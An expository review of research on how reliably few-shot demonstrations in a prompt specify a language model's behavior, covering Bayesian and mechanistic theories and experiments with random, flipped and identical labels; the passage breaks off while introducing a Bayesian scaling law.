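# How Reliably Do In-Context Examples Specify What a Language Model Should Do?

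## What it means to specify behavior by example

A language model is a computer program that continues a given text, called the prompt. A user can show the model what to do by writing a prompt that contains a few example inputs, each with the desired output, followed by a new input without one. The model then produces the missing output, with no retraining. This method is quick, and some things, such as a format, a tone, or the boundary between two categories, are easier to show than to describe.

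The ability comes from pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. The developer runs the model over a large body of text and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gives more probability to the token that actually comes next. A base model has had only this training. Most models the public uses are instruction-tuned, meaning developers have trained them further to follow requests and behave as assistants. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), this extra training is why ChatGPT can handle a bare question without lengthy examples. The difference is one of degree, because even base models adapt somewhat to written instructions, as *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) points out.

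Here is a short prompt that asks for film reviews to be sorted by example alone:

```
A warm, funny film. -> positive
I walked out after an hour. -> negative
The cast is superb. -> positive
I want my money back. ->
```

Each of the first three lines is a demonstration, or "shot". The answers that appear in the demonstrations, "positive" and "negative", make up the label set. A competent model will complete the last line with "negative". A prompt with no demonstrations is zero-shot, one with a handful is few-shot, and one with dozens to thousands is many-shot.

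In-context learning is any change in a model's behavior that comes from material in its prompt while its weights stay the same. The term became common after Brown, Mann and colleagues published *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). They trained GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion weights, on 300 billion tokens, then tested it with the weights frozen. Its prompt could hold 2,048 tokens, enough for roughly 10 to 100 demonstrations. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, its accuracy rose from 64.3% with no demonstrations to 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several.

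A more telling case was LAMBADA, a test in which the model must supply the last word of a passage. Nothing in the text indicates that the passage ends there, so an ordinary language model gives some probability to words that would continue the sentence. Brown and colleagues rewrote the test as fill-in-the-blank demonstrations, which showed that the answer should be exactly one word. GPT-3's accuracy rose from 76.2% zero-shot to 86.4% with several demonstrations, but fell to 72.5% with only one. For the smallest model in the series, the format lowered performance by almost 20% even with several demonstrations. The examples therefore conveyed a convention that the bare text did not, but only when there was more than one of them and the model was large enough.

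The older way to use examples is fine-tuning, in which a developer trains the model further on them, changing its weights. Brown and colleagues reported that fine-tuning usually requires thousands to hundreds of thousands of labeled examples per task. They also expected demonstrations in a prompt to be less likely to teach the model accidental features of a narrow training set, but only controlled comparisons of the two methods can show whether this is true.

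### Five tests of a specification

Brown and colleagues described the prompt as "a form of task specification". A specification is whatever its author relies on to determine the desired behavior in cases it doesn't list. The prompt above lists three reviews, but its author presumably has thousands in mind, along with an intended rule that maps each one to a label. The examples are a reliable specification to the extent that the model follows the intended rule on reviews the prompt doesn't list. There are at least five things to check.

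1. The examples single out the intended rule. The three reviews fit "label by sentiment", but they fit "label it negative if it starts with *I*" equally well, and both rules give the same answer for the fourth line. They part ways at "I laughed until I cried." Demonstrations that fit two or more rules which disagree on other inputs are underspecified.
2. The model acts on the examples, against its prior and against other text. A model's prior is how strongly it favors a rule or answer before it reads the demonstrations. An author who uses "positive" for bad reviews (as a doctor does for bad test results) is working against a strong one, and a written instruction elsewhere in the prompt may pull in yet another direction.
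3. Irrelevant changes do not matter. Swapping the first two reviews, or typing a colon in place of the arrow, leaves the intended rule exactly where it was.
4. The behavior holds on unfamiliar inputs, such as a review in Portuguese or one that runs to ten pages. The technical name for a difference between the cases a model was shown and those it meets in use is distribution shift.
5. Outsiders cannot easily overwrite it. The reviews come from strangers, and a stranger can write a "review" that contains three fake demonstrations of its own.

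GPT-3's scores are only weak evidence of how it would do on these tests. For most datasets, Brown and colleagues drew the demonstrations at random from the task's own training set, so the test questions resembled the demonstrations, and no one was trying to interfere. A model could score well under those conditions and still fail any of the five tests.

### Examples as evidence about a rule

Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether a model that improves with demonstrations is learning a new mapping from them (task learning) or using them to identify a task it already knows from pretraining (task recognition). They thought GPT-3 did some of each, depending on the task. Translation had to come from pretraining, whereas unscrambling words or using a made-up word looked more like learning from the demonstrations.

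The best-known theory of the recognition side comes from *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021). It treats the demonstrations as evidence about a hidden property of the text, which the paper calls its "concept". Documents usually follow a consistent pattern. A Wikipedia biography, for example, tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict such text well, a model has to infer early on what kind of document the text comes from. The prompt "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was" has the name-to-nationality pattern of a biography, though it isn't one, and GPT-3 continues it with "Polish".

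With "rule" in place of "concept", the account comes down to Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence:

P(rule | examples) ∝ P(rule) × P(examples | rule)

The term on the left, the posterior, is the weight a rule has after the model processes the demonstrations. P(rule) is the prior, which on this account reflects how common text following that rule was in pretraining. P(examples | rule), the likelihood, is the probability that text following the rule would look like these demonstrations, including their inputs. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so after the multiplication one rescales the weights of all the rules to sum to one. The model need not settle on a single rule, because its answer to the new input is an average of the answers under every rule, weighted by the rules' posteriors.

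For example, suppose a model starts with odds of 99 to 1 in favor of ordinary sentiment labels over reversed ones, and each reversed demonstration is nine times as probable under the reversed rule. One demonstration cuts the odds to 11 to 1, and a second cuts them to 99 to 81. After three, the odds favor the reversed rule by about 7 to 1. But if two rules make the demonstrations equally probable, as with the reviews that happen to start with *I*, the likelihoods cancel and the odds stay at their prior value, no matter how many more examples of the same sort are added.

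Xie and colleagues proved a version of this for an artificial setting in which each pretraining document comes from a hidden Markov model (a random process that steps between unseen states and emits a token at each). As demonstrations accumulate, the weight of every rival concept relative to the right one shrinks toward zero, and the model's prediction becomes the best one possible. For this to happen, each example must carry enough information about the right concept to outweigh the noise from transitions that natural text lacks, like the jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Longer examples help because the inputs are also evidence about the concept.

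The proof also assumes that the pretraining mixture included the right concept. Xie and colleagues tested this by training small models on about 10 million tokens of synthetic text built from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, as the theory requires, but in-context learning failed on prompts built from five other concepts. Accuracy also differed by 10 to 40% between orderings of the same four examples, even though the training data was made to suit the theory. The formula above does not explain this difference, since a product of separate likelihoods is the same in any order.

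*The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2023) extended the argument to finite numbers of demonstrations, imperfectly trained models and mixtures of tasks more general than hidden Markov models. The result assumes that no task in the mixture is vanishingly rare, that every token always has some minimum probability, and that text before a line break is nearly independent of text after it. The tasks must also be different enough to tell apart, with a clear margin between the right answer and the others. Under these assumptions, the relative weight of the wrong tasks falls exponentially with the number of demonstrations.

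Surprisingly, the result still holds when someone randomly flips the labels in the prompt, because the inputs alone can be enough to identify the task and the model already has the right answers from pretraining. Wies and colleagues therefore conclude that in-context learning, in this setting, "is more about identifying the task than about learning it", and they connect this conclusion with experiments on real models given random labels. This helps a prompt author whose examples contain a few mistakes. But if the author wants an unusual mapping, the model may recognize the task from its inputs and supply the usual answers. Wies and colleagues leave tasks absent from pretraining as an open question.

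It is less certain how much of this carries over to commercial models. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that the theorem of Xie and colleagues does not cover arbitrary natural-language prompts, but accepts, based on controlled tests from 2026, that trained models can approximate exact Bayesian prediction. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) applies the Bayesian framework to large models in practical use. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025), a theoretical treatment, concludes that performance at the time of use is limited by remaining uncertainty about the task, "not by pretraining alone". If that is right, a better-trained model cannot fully make up for uninformative examples.

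### Rival accounts

Gradient descent is the procedure that trains neural networks: measure the error, nudge the weights so as to reduce it, repeat. One rival to the Bayesian account holds that a model does something equivalent as it processes the demonstrations, except that it adjusts a temporary rule in its internal activity and leaves the weights alone. The mathematics is clearest in simplified models. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, describe a cut-down transformer (the network design behind most language models) trained on random linear regression problems, where each layer carries out one step of gradient descent. After a single step, the prediction for a new input *x* is proportional to

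Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

This is the sum of the demonstrated outputs yᵢ, each weighted by how similar its input xᵢ is to *x*. If large models work this way, labels should matter a lot, and demonstrations should be able to teach a model a mapping that was absent from pretraining. A wrong label would do the most harm to predictions for inputs similar to its own, and the demonstrations would give little guidance on an input unlike any of theirs. Wies and colleagues object that this work shows what a transformer can compute, but not why pretraining on natural text would produce weights that compute it.

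*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) looked for the mechanism inside the model. It studied attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens in a transformer, and focused on those that complete repeated patterns. If token B followed token A earlier in the text, then when A appears again, such a head attends to the earlier B and raises the probability that B comes next. The paper proposed that a looser version of this process, which also matches tokens similar to A, accounts for most in-context learning. The evidence was causal for small models and mostly correlational for large ones. If examples specify behavior through this kind of copying, they should work well for inputs similar to those demonstrated. The specification should also be easy to hijack, because the copying doesn't depend on who wrote the pattern.

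*In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (2023) found that a single vector can largely replace demonstrations of a simple task. Hendel, Geva and Globerson gave models demonstrations followed by a dummy input, and recorded the model's internal state as a vector, or list of numbers, partway through its layers at the arrow just before the answer. They then inserted this vector into a run with a new input and no demonstrations. Across 18 tasks and several open models, the vector preserved about 80 to 90% of normal few-shot accuracy, while accuracy with neither vector nor demonstrations was 10 to 20%. When the prompt demonstrated one task and the vector came from another, the models mostly performed the vector's task. For example, with demonstrations of "give the next letter" and a vector for "make it uppercase", the model produced the uppercase letter 77% of the time.

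A compact summary like this should make behavior consistent across inputs, but it is likely to lose detail, since a rule with many exceptions may not fit. Dong and colleagues found a similar limit. They argue that a task vector acts as a single blended demonstration, and they confirmed in real language models that it fails on certain one-to-one mappings that no single demonstration can convey. Hendel and colleagues tested only simple tasks with one-token answers, so their high figures may overstate how well the method works.

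Which attention heads a model uses to learn from examples seems to depend on the task. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) disabled heads in 12 models of up to 7 billion weights, using prompts with ten demonstrations. Accuracy depended mainly on the heads that carry task vectors. In models above 1 billion weights, disabling induction heads did about as little harm as disabling random heads, as long as the top task-vector heads stayed intact. But in *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), disabling the induction heads reduced models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights to chance accuracy. That paper used synthetic token sequences, where the model had to learn the pattern from the prompt, while Yin and Steinhardt used natural-language tasks, including many, like naming a country's capital, whose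 answers a model could already know. Yin and Steinhardt also found that many task-vector heads began as induction heads early in training and changed later, but they never saw the reverse.

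## What the model takes from examples: format, answers and the rule

The line "A warm, funny film. -> positive" shows a model a layout (some text, an arrow, one word), a kind of input (short film reviews in English), one of the possible labels, and one instance of the intended rule (this review gets this label). The prompt's author usually cares most about the rule. But a model that can already judge sentiment could do well using just the layout, the reviews and the two label words, while ignoring which label goes with which review. To find out which components a model uses, researchers corrupt one and keep the others.

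### Random labels

The best-known experiment of this kind is in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022). It tested six language models, from GPT-2 Large (774 million weights) to GPT-3, using two methods for each. In the direct method, the model reads the demonstrations and the new input, and its answer is the label it gives the highest probability. In the channel method, the model reads each candidate label before the input, and its answer is the label that makes the input most probable. The datasets covered 16 classification tasks, such as sentiment, paraphrase and hate speech detection, and 10 sets of multiple-choice questions. To save resources, the two largest models were tested on only six of the 26 datasets.

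Min and colleagues put 16 demonstrations in each prompt and compared correct labels with labels drawn at random from the label set. Random labels lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points in nearly every setup. The average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

With two labels, a randomly chosen label is right half the time, so these prompts still gave some evidence for the rule. The team therefore also tested prompts in which every label was wrong. In multiple choice, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, kept 97% of the benefit of demonstrations. Its classification score fell by nearly 10% but was still better than with no demonstrations.

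Further tests, on nine of the datasets, spoiled the other components. The first two rows below compare each change with ordinary random labels.

| Change to the demonstrations | What remains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated news sentences replace the inputs | Layout and label set | 3 to 16 points lower in three of four setups |
| Random English words replace the labels | Layout and kind of input | 5 to 16 points lower with the direct method, 0 to 2 with the channel method |
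| Inputs without labels, or labels without inputs | No pairs | About the same as no demonstrations, or worse |

Losing the layout removed the benefit of the demonstrations. With the layout intact, little else was necessary in some setups. MetaICL, a version of GPT-2 Large with extra training on tasks presented as demonstrations, kept 95% of the benefit in classification under the direct method when the prompt paired unrelated sentences with random labels. Min and colleagues suggest that a series of input-label pairs leads the model to complete one more pair. They also tried repeating the test input in every demonstration, each time with a random label, and this did much worse than most other variants. They attribute this to the unchanging text looking like part of the separator between examples.

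They concluded that a model "may ignore the task defined by the demonstrations" and use its prior instead. That would leave only task recognition, which would be a problem for anyone who wants to specify behavior by example.

### Why the averages mislead

*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) reran the experiment on 17 classification datasets with GPT-J and the larger GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion weights. It used the direct method and measured plain accuracy, whereas Min and colleagues had used a score that counts all classes equally. On average, accuracy fell by about 0.3 points for each percentage point of wrong labels, or roughly 30 points when every label was wrong.

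The effect of random labels varied widely between datasets. On SST-2, a standard set of film-review sentences, GPT-J scored 90% with correct labels and 54% with random ones, which was worse than the 75% it scored with no demonstrations. When the task was to decide whether two medical questions mean the same thing, it scored 51% with correct labels and 50% with random ones. Correct labels made no difference there because GPT-J was guessing either way. Averaging the two datasets would give a moderate effect that neither shows.

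To separate the value of correct labels from the value of having demonstrations at all, the paper defines an effect ratio:

(score with correct labels − score with random labels) / (score with correct labels − score with no demonstrations)

The ratio is capped between 0 and 1. On SST-2, GPT-NeoX scores 88.3% with correct labels, 84.9% with random labels and 74.5% without demonstrations, which gives a ratio of about 0.24. Correct labels therefore account for about a quarter of the improvement from demonstrations, and the rest remains when the labels are randomized. For GPT-J on the same dataset, the ratio reaches the cap of 1. How much correct labels matter can therefore differ between two models of similar design, even on the same dataset.

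A benchmark average can hide this dependence in several ways. The simplest is that a model that scores at chance with correct labels has no accuracy to lose when the labels are wrong. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* found that the datasets where label correctness made little difference were mostly those the models could not do. Min and colleagues themselves noted that several of their direct setups did no better than guessing on many classification datasets.

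The choice of method also matters. On a dataset of financial news sentences, GPT-J lost nearly 14 points in Min and colleagues' tests, which was their most extreme case and used the channel method. With the direct method and plain accuracy, *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* recorded a fall from 71% to 20%. Not all of that loss concerns the rule, however. Labels drawn evenly from three classes also misrepresent how common each class is. When the researchers shuffled the correct labels among the same 16 inputs, which preserves the proportions, accuracy was 45%. (Where one class dominates, shuffling also leaves more labels right by accident.)

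Accuracy can also miss the effect of random labels, because it changes only when the model's top answer changes. If random labels cut the probability of the right answer from 95% to 60%, accuracy stays the same. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, therefore measured log likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct label. They tested models with up to 70 billion weights on nine tasks, using from zero demonstrations to as many as would fit. In the largest model, LLaMA-2 70B, random labels lowered the average log likelihood on all nine tasks. The drop was 0.51 on SST-2, which corresponds to multiplying a typical probability of the right answer by 0.6, but only 0.04 on one paraphrase task.

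The damage grew with the number of demonstrations and was greater in larger models. Kossen and colleagues argue that Min and colleagues saw little effect partly because they stopped at 16 demonstrations and mostly used smaller models.

The model may also have seen familiar benchmarks in training. Golchin, Surdeanu and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in In-Context Learning*, gave GPT-4 the first part of items from public datasets and had it produce the rest. With no examples of such completions in the prompt, GPT-4 reproduced 11 to 16.5% of the items exactly or nearly exactly. It reproduced 18 to 63.5% with 25 or 50 examples, and 24 to 75% with 100 or 200. Most of the increase came from the text of the examples, whether or not they included labels. Where demonstrations improved GPT-4's performance on the datasets' tasks, the improvement correlated strongly with the amount of memorized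 text. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that demonstrations may help by prompting the model to recall memorized text, without conveying any rule.

Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, found that models from the open Pythia family can continue patterns of random tokens. The models are very unlikely to have seen these patterns in training, so memorization cannot be the whole explanation. But they did worse when the patterns used rare tokens, so they were not applying a fully general copying procedure.

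### Recognizing a task and learning one

Task recognition and task learning make different predictions about spoiled labels. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, define recognition as the case where the pairing carries no information:

P(answer | new input, pairs) = P(answer | new input, inputs, labels)

The right-hand side includes the collections of inputs and labels, but not which label belongs to which input. If this equation holds, randomizing the labels does not hurt performance, whereas task learning needs the correct pairing.

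Pan and colleagues compared three kinds of prompt on 16 classification datasets, using GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models with between 350 million and 175 billion weights. The first kind had correct labels. The second had random labels, so only recognizing the task could help. The third kept the correct pairing of inputs and labels but replaced the label words with arbitrary symbols, so "positive" might become "1" in one prompt and "0" in the next. It also dropped any wording that would reveal the task, so a model could do well only by using the pairs.

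With random labels, even the smallest models scored well above chance. The 350-million-weight version of GPT-3 scored about 10 points above guessing with eight demonstrations. But these scores hardly rose with model size or with more demonstrations. With arbitrary symbols as labels, small models scored low regardless of the number of demonstrations, while large models improved steeply as demonstrations were added. With 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models scored as well with arbitrary symbols as with ordinary labels.

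This largely reconciles the earlier results. Small models with few demonstrations mostly recognize tasks, so random labels do little harm. Larger models also learn from the pairs, so random labels can hurt them more. Wies and colleagues' theory of task identification fits the flat scores for random labels better than the rising scores for symbols.

However, arbitrary symbols are a limited test of learning, because a model that already sorts reviews by sentiment needs to learn only that "1" stands for the positive ones. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that this relabeling could count as "an advanced form of 'task recognition'".

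Kossen and colleagues came closer to testing a new rule. They took private messages that two of them had exchanged and asked models to identify who wrote each one. The messages were not in any training data, so although the models had presumably learned what authorship is, they could learn which style belonged to which writer only from the demonstrations. All but one of the models did better than chance, and LLaMA-2 improved as it got more examples. Demonstrations can therefore convey a rule in a fairly strict sense. Rules that contradict what a model learned in training are harder to convey, and Kossen and colleagues found that models remained less certain on reversed labels than on ordinary ones.

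Recognition and learning may interfere with each other. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, tracked both abilities throughout pretraining and found that they compete. In-context learning was worse when the competition was stronger.

When labels are ordinary words, a model can use both the meaning of the words and the examples. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a study of detecting illegal advertising, compared meaningful labels such as "gambling" with abstract ones. The meaningful labels gave better results at every number of demonstrations tested, but the abstract labels still gave better results than a prompt with no demonstrations.

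### When every example has the same answer

Demonstrations with random labels still include the full set of labels. In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) tested demonstrations that all share one label on six base models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families, with 0.8 to 8 billion weights. In the main task, the model reads a short description and names the animal, as in "barks, fetches sticks: dog". When all eight demonstrations had the label "cat" and the new input described a dog, five of the models scored 0 or 1% and the sixth scored 12%. With balanced labels, they scored 51 to 86%. Three of the models showed the same collapse on sentiment, temperature and size.

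These scores include only inputs whose correct answer is the missing label. A model that always answers "cat" gets 0% on dogs and 100% on cats, so the result shows that the models repeat the label they were given, not that they are worse than chance overall. Accuracy collapsed in the same way when the two animals' roles were swapped.

Next, Liu gave each demonstration one of five nonsense labels: "foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" or "orb". The models put 42 to 67% of their probability on those five words, and less than 0.2% on "dog". Liu concludes that a model treats the words in the label slot as a complete list of allowed answers and retrieves one of them, whether or not it makes sense.

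#### Is the right answer there and then lost?

Liu also looked for the correct answer inside the network using the logit lens, which converts a model's internal state at an intermediate layer into word probabilities, as if that layer were the last. In Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, the correct answer "dog" had a higher probability than "cat" in nearly 100% of cases around layers 9 to 11, even when every demonstration was labeled "cat". By layer 14 the figure was 0%. Liu interprets this to mean that the model computes the right answer and its upper layers then override it.

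In a second experiment, Liu ran Pythia-1B on a prompt with identical labels, but replaced the output of the attention heads in three layers with their output from a matching balanced prompt. The probability of "dog" rose from 4.8% to 43.1%, almost exactly its level under the balanced prompt. In Llama-3.2-1B, the same replacement in five layers recovered 89% of the difference between the two prompts.

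The intervention is good evidence about where the labels have their effect, but the claim that the model first finds the right answer is less certain. With balanced labels, accuracy also fell from about 100% in the middle layers to 49% at the output, so something other than identical labels causes much of the loss in the upper layers. All the test inputs also described dogs, so a middle layer that ranked "dog" above "cat" for every input would score 100% too.

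#### Does this refute the Bayesian account?

Liu presents the findings as inconsistent with the Bayesian theory of Xie and colleagues. The collapse under identical labels does not show an inconsistency, because identical labels are also evidence for the task "always answer *cat*". Liu partly concedes this point.

Suppose four of the eight inputs describe dogs, and 90% of labels follow whichever rule is in use. Each dog labeled "cat" is then nine times as probable under "always answer *cat*" as under "name the animal". Four such examples favor the constant rule by 9⁴, or 6,561 to 1. If all eight inputs describe cats, both rules fit perfectly and the choice between them depends on the prior. In the largest model, accuracy fell from 42% with seven "cat" labels to 0% with eight. A Bayesian learner could behave this way too, since one exception rules out a strict constant rule.

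The nonsense words are a better challenge. Liu argues that they correspond to no coherent task, so a Bayesian learner should learn nothing from them and go back to giving sensible answers. But eight nonsense answers in a row are strong evidence against "name the animal" and for something like "answer with a word from this odd list". It is an open question whether a model could have learned such a rule in pretraining, but Bayesian inference allows for it.

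The 0.2% figure shows that nonsense labels failed to make "dog" more probable, not that they suppressed it, since "dog" was an improbable next word to begin with. In a related test with four animals and no demonstrations, the models gave the correct name a probability of 0.2% or less, although they still ranked it first among the four in at least 80% of cases.

The four-animal test also provides some evidence against Liu's own account. On that account, models should treat "dog" as unavailable when the demonstrations use only "cat", "bird" and "fish". Pythia-1B nearly did, giving "dog" 3.5%. But Llama-3.2-1B gave it 35% and the 8-billion-weight Qwen model gave it 41%, compared with 56% and 82% when the labels were balanced. These two models seem to have generalized from three animal names to a fourth, as a Bayesian learner would.

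Liu's last argument is that no Bayesian calculation would produce the right answer midway and then discard it. But the Bayesian account describes how a model's output depends on its prompt, not the order of the steps inside the model. A network could well compute the answer under the rule "name the animal" first and then give that rule little weight.

The study shows a severe failure, but its theoretical conclusion is too strong and its scope is narrow. Only one of the base models had as many as 8 billion weights, far fewer than today's leading systems, and nearly all the answers were single words. Instruction-tuned models failed in a similar way when given the bare prompt, with gaps of 52 to 87 points between balanced and identical labels. In their usual chat format, the gap shrank to 18 points for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and reversed for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

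### What an author can count on

Examples convey format more reliably than anything else. *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) shuffled the labels among the recordings shown to models that take audio input, and the models followed the demonstrated format as well as before in all the core tasks. In Liu's tests, labels such as "very positive" raised the probability that the answer would start with "very" from under 0.1% to between 74 and 98%.

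Even so, an author should count how many outputs have the right form. *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025) gave instruction-tuned models multiple-choice questions and varied the style of the option labels. Three demonstrations only modestly increased the share of answers that used a permitted label. Most models kept to number labels almost perfectly, but some did more than 80 points worse with letters or Roman numerals.

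The examples should include every allowed answer at least once. When "dog" was missing from the examples in Liu's four-animal test, accuracy on dogs was at most 46%, compared with at least 78% when the labels were balanced. Automatically assembled prompts need particular care, because a search for examples similar to the new input can easily return eight with the same label.

Whether the examples convey the rule itself depends on the model and the task, so the prompt's author has to test it. One way is to shuffle the labels and run the prompt again. If the results stay the same, the model is taking its answers from its prior, and the examples probably haven't conveyed any unusual boundary the author had in mind. If the results get worse, the pairing of texts and labels matters, but there may still be a simpler explanation than a learned rule. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*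 (2026) points out that similar labeled examples can be used to classify a new text without a language model, by matching it to its nearest neighbors, so it compares language models with that method using the same examples.

Correct labels are still worth the effort because consistent mistakes do more harm than random labels, whose effect is mild. In *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (2026), wrong labels that all pointed to the same rival answer lowered scores by 13.2 points more than wrong labels spread over several answers. Random errors partly cancel out, whereas a labeler who always confuses the same two categories is in effect demonstrating a different rule. The paper also found that a missing example does less harm than a wrong one, and it advises leaving out any example whose label is in doubt.

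## How examples accumulate against what the model already believes

Suppose a prompt reverses every label, so that praise is "negative" and complaints are "positive". The demonstrations are consistent and the rule is simple, but it conflicts with the model's prior, because these words had their ordinary meanings in nearly all of the training text. Experiments with flipped labels therefore measure how much evidence it takes to override that prior.

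### Flipped labels and model size

Wei and colleagues ran the best-known of these experiments on five model families from OpenAI and Google (*Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, 2023). They put 16 demonstrations of each class in the prompt and flipped a growing share of the labels, but scored the model's answers against the unflipped labels. On a task with two labels, a model that follows flipped demonstrations should score below 50%.

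Small models hardly changed their answers when the demonstrations' labels were flipped. The accuracy of the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, fell only to about the level of guessing. But the accuracy of text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned successor, fell from 90.3% with no labels flipped to 22.5% with all of them flipped, so it gave the demonstrated answer about three times in four. Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override a prior emerges with scale. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) found the same trend in base and chat models, using 16 demonstrations in total.

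Instruction tuning apparently made the models better at learning from pairs, but also more attached to the usual meanings of words. When the labels were "foo" and "bar", Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version of Google's base model PaLM, did better than PaLM, by 9.6 points at the smallest size. When all the labels were flipped, PaLM followed them often enough that its accuracy fell as low as 31%, while Flan-PaLM's never fell below chance.

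Kossen and colleagues found that models learn arbitrary labels more slowly than ordinary ones but faster than flipped ones. This suggests that someone who needs "positive" to mean a bad review could ask the model for "A" or "B" instead, then use code to replace those labels with the required words.

### Small models and "semantic anchors"

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested whether newer small models can invert labels. The study used eight open models from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families, with 1 to 12 billion weights, and eight datasets covering sentiment, logical inference, paraphrase, hate speech and news topics. Each prompt had one to eight demonstrations, with labels that were either correct or systematically swapped.

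Krishna Kumar's main result is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero, and the paper concludes that a few examples cannot change the meaning of labels in models of this size. But the rate counts answers that match both the true label and the swapped label. Those two labels always differ, so even a model that inverted every label perfectly would score zero.

Counting how often the answers match each label separately is more informative. With eight flipped demonstrations, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the true label for 47.4% of the film reviews in SST-2 and the flipped label for 52.6%. Without demonstrations, it was right 90.4% of the time, so eight examples moved it about halfway towards the flipped labels. On the two sentiment datasets, one flipped example lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points, and eight lowered it by more than 40. The study tested no more than eight examples, so it doesn't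 show what 16 or 60 would have done. The prompts also included a written request to classify each review's sentiment, which favored the labels' usual meanings.

The evidence for anchors is stronger on tasks with more than two labels. On news topics, accuracy fell from 76.0% to 43.9%, but only 20.8% of the answers matched the demonstrated mapping. About a third matched neither the original mapping nor the demonstrated one, so the model had partly stopped following the original without learning its replacement.

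Even smaller models can learn something from flipped labels. Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, tested seven base models with about 1 billion weights each and scored them against the flipped labels. All seven did better with flipped demonstrations than with none, and most of them improved further as the number of demonstrations rose toward 32. These gains do not show full inversion, because a model that initially follows the ordinary labels scores well below chance on this test, so even a rise to chance counts as a gain.

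Kossen and colleagues are more pessimistic. In their tests, models learned flipped labels up to a point and then stopped improving, even when the demonstrations filled the whole prompt. They concluded that examples can't remove the effect of what a model learns in pretraining. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) reports a similar problem on a puzzle about whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point. When "yes" and "no" were swapped, a prompted model did badly and fine-tuned models did much better.

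### Larger and newer models

Current commercial models often follow demonstrations that contradict well-known facts. In *When Context Misleads*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,500 prompts, each with several examples that consistently follow a false rule in one of seven subjects, such as physics or history. They worded the prompts to hint that the rule is someone's private theory, and the correct response to the last question is the real answer. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the real answer 50% of the time and the demonstrated one 40% of the time. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the figures were 13% and 82%.

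In tests on the Qwen3 base models, Li and colleagues found that the examples affected the answers more than the written statement of the theory did. Among answers that matched either the real rule or the false one, removing the examples raised the share matching the real rule by about 30 points, whereas removing the written statement raised it by less than 8. That share was also slightly lower for larger Qwen3 models than for small ones (24.1% at 14 billion weights, 27.6% at 0.6 billion). The benchmark treats following the examples as an error, but an author who wanted the model to use the false rule would count it as a success.

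Larger models also benefit more from examples that direct them to evidence their prior would override. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested models on edited pictures, such as a peacock with three legs. Models often answer "2" when asked to count the legs. Sixteen demonstrations raised accuracy on such pictures by 27.2 points in a Qwen model with 235 billion weights and by 15.1 points in one with 32 billion. Accuracy on ordinary pictures barely changed. The gains were smaller in models with 4 and 8 billion weights. This test is presumably easier than flipped labels, because the model only has to count the legs, which it can already do, instead of answering from habit.

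### When the model has to state the rule

A strong prior can still outweigh the examples in a capable model when the task is to write down a rule. In *On the Role of Model Prior in Real-World Inductive Reasoning*, Liu, Yu and He (2024) gave 30 labeled examples from each of five real datasets to GPT-4o. The tasks included telling genuine hotel reviews from fake ones and spotting pneumonia in chest X-rays. GPT-4o wrote five hypotheses about what distinguishes the positive class, and the researchers used each one to classify new cases.

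The best hypothesis reached an average accuracy of 68.56% when GPT-4o had the examples and 68.62% when it had none. With all the labels flipped, accuracy was 65.15% in one layout and 67.49% in another. If GPT-4o had taken its hypotheses from the examples, flipping the labels should have reversed them and lowered accuracy to about 31%. Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro also did about as well without examples as with them.

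The likely reason is that the prompt described each task in words, so the model could write a plausible hypothesis from general knowledge. Labeled data was slightly more useful for checking hypotheses than for suggesting them. When the researchers ranked the hypotheses by their accuracy on labeled cases and asked GPT-4o to improve on the best, accuracy rose to 70.4%, even with no examples in the prompt. A model's summary of "the pattern in these examples" is therefore poor evidence that it used them.

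### A scaling law from Bayes' rule

These experiments mostly compare a few fixed numbers of examples. A scaling law is a formula that covers any number of them, and Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) derived one from Bayes' rule in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*. Its simplest form has two candidates: the demonstrated task, with prior ρ₊, and an alternative that covers everything else, with prior ρ₋. A typical example has probability P₊ under the demonstrated task and a lower probability, P₋, under the alternative.

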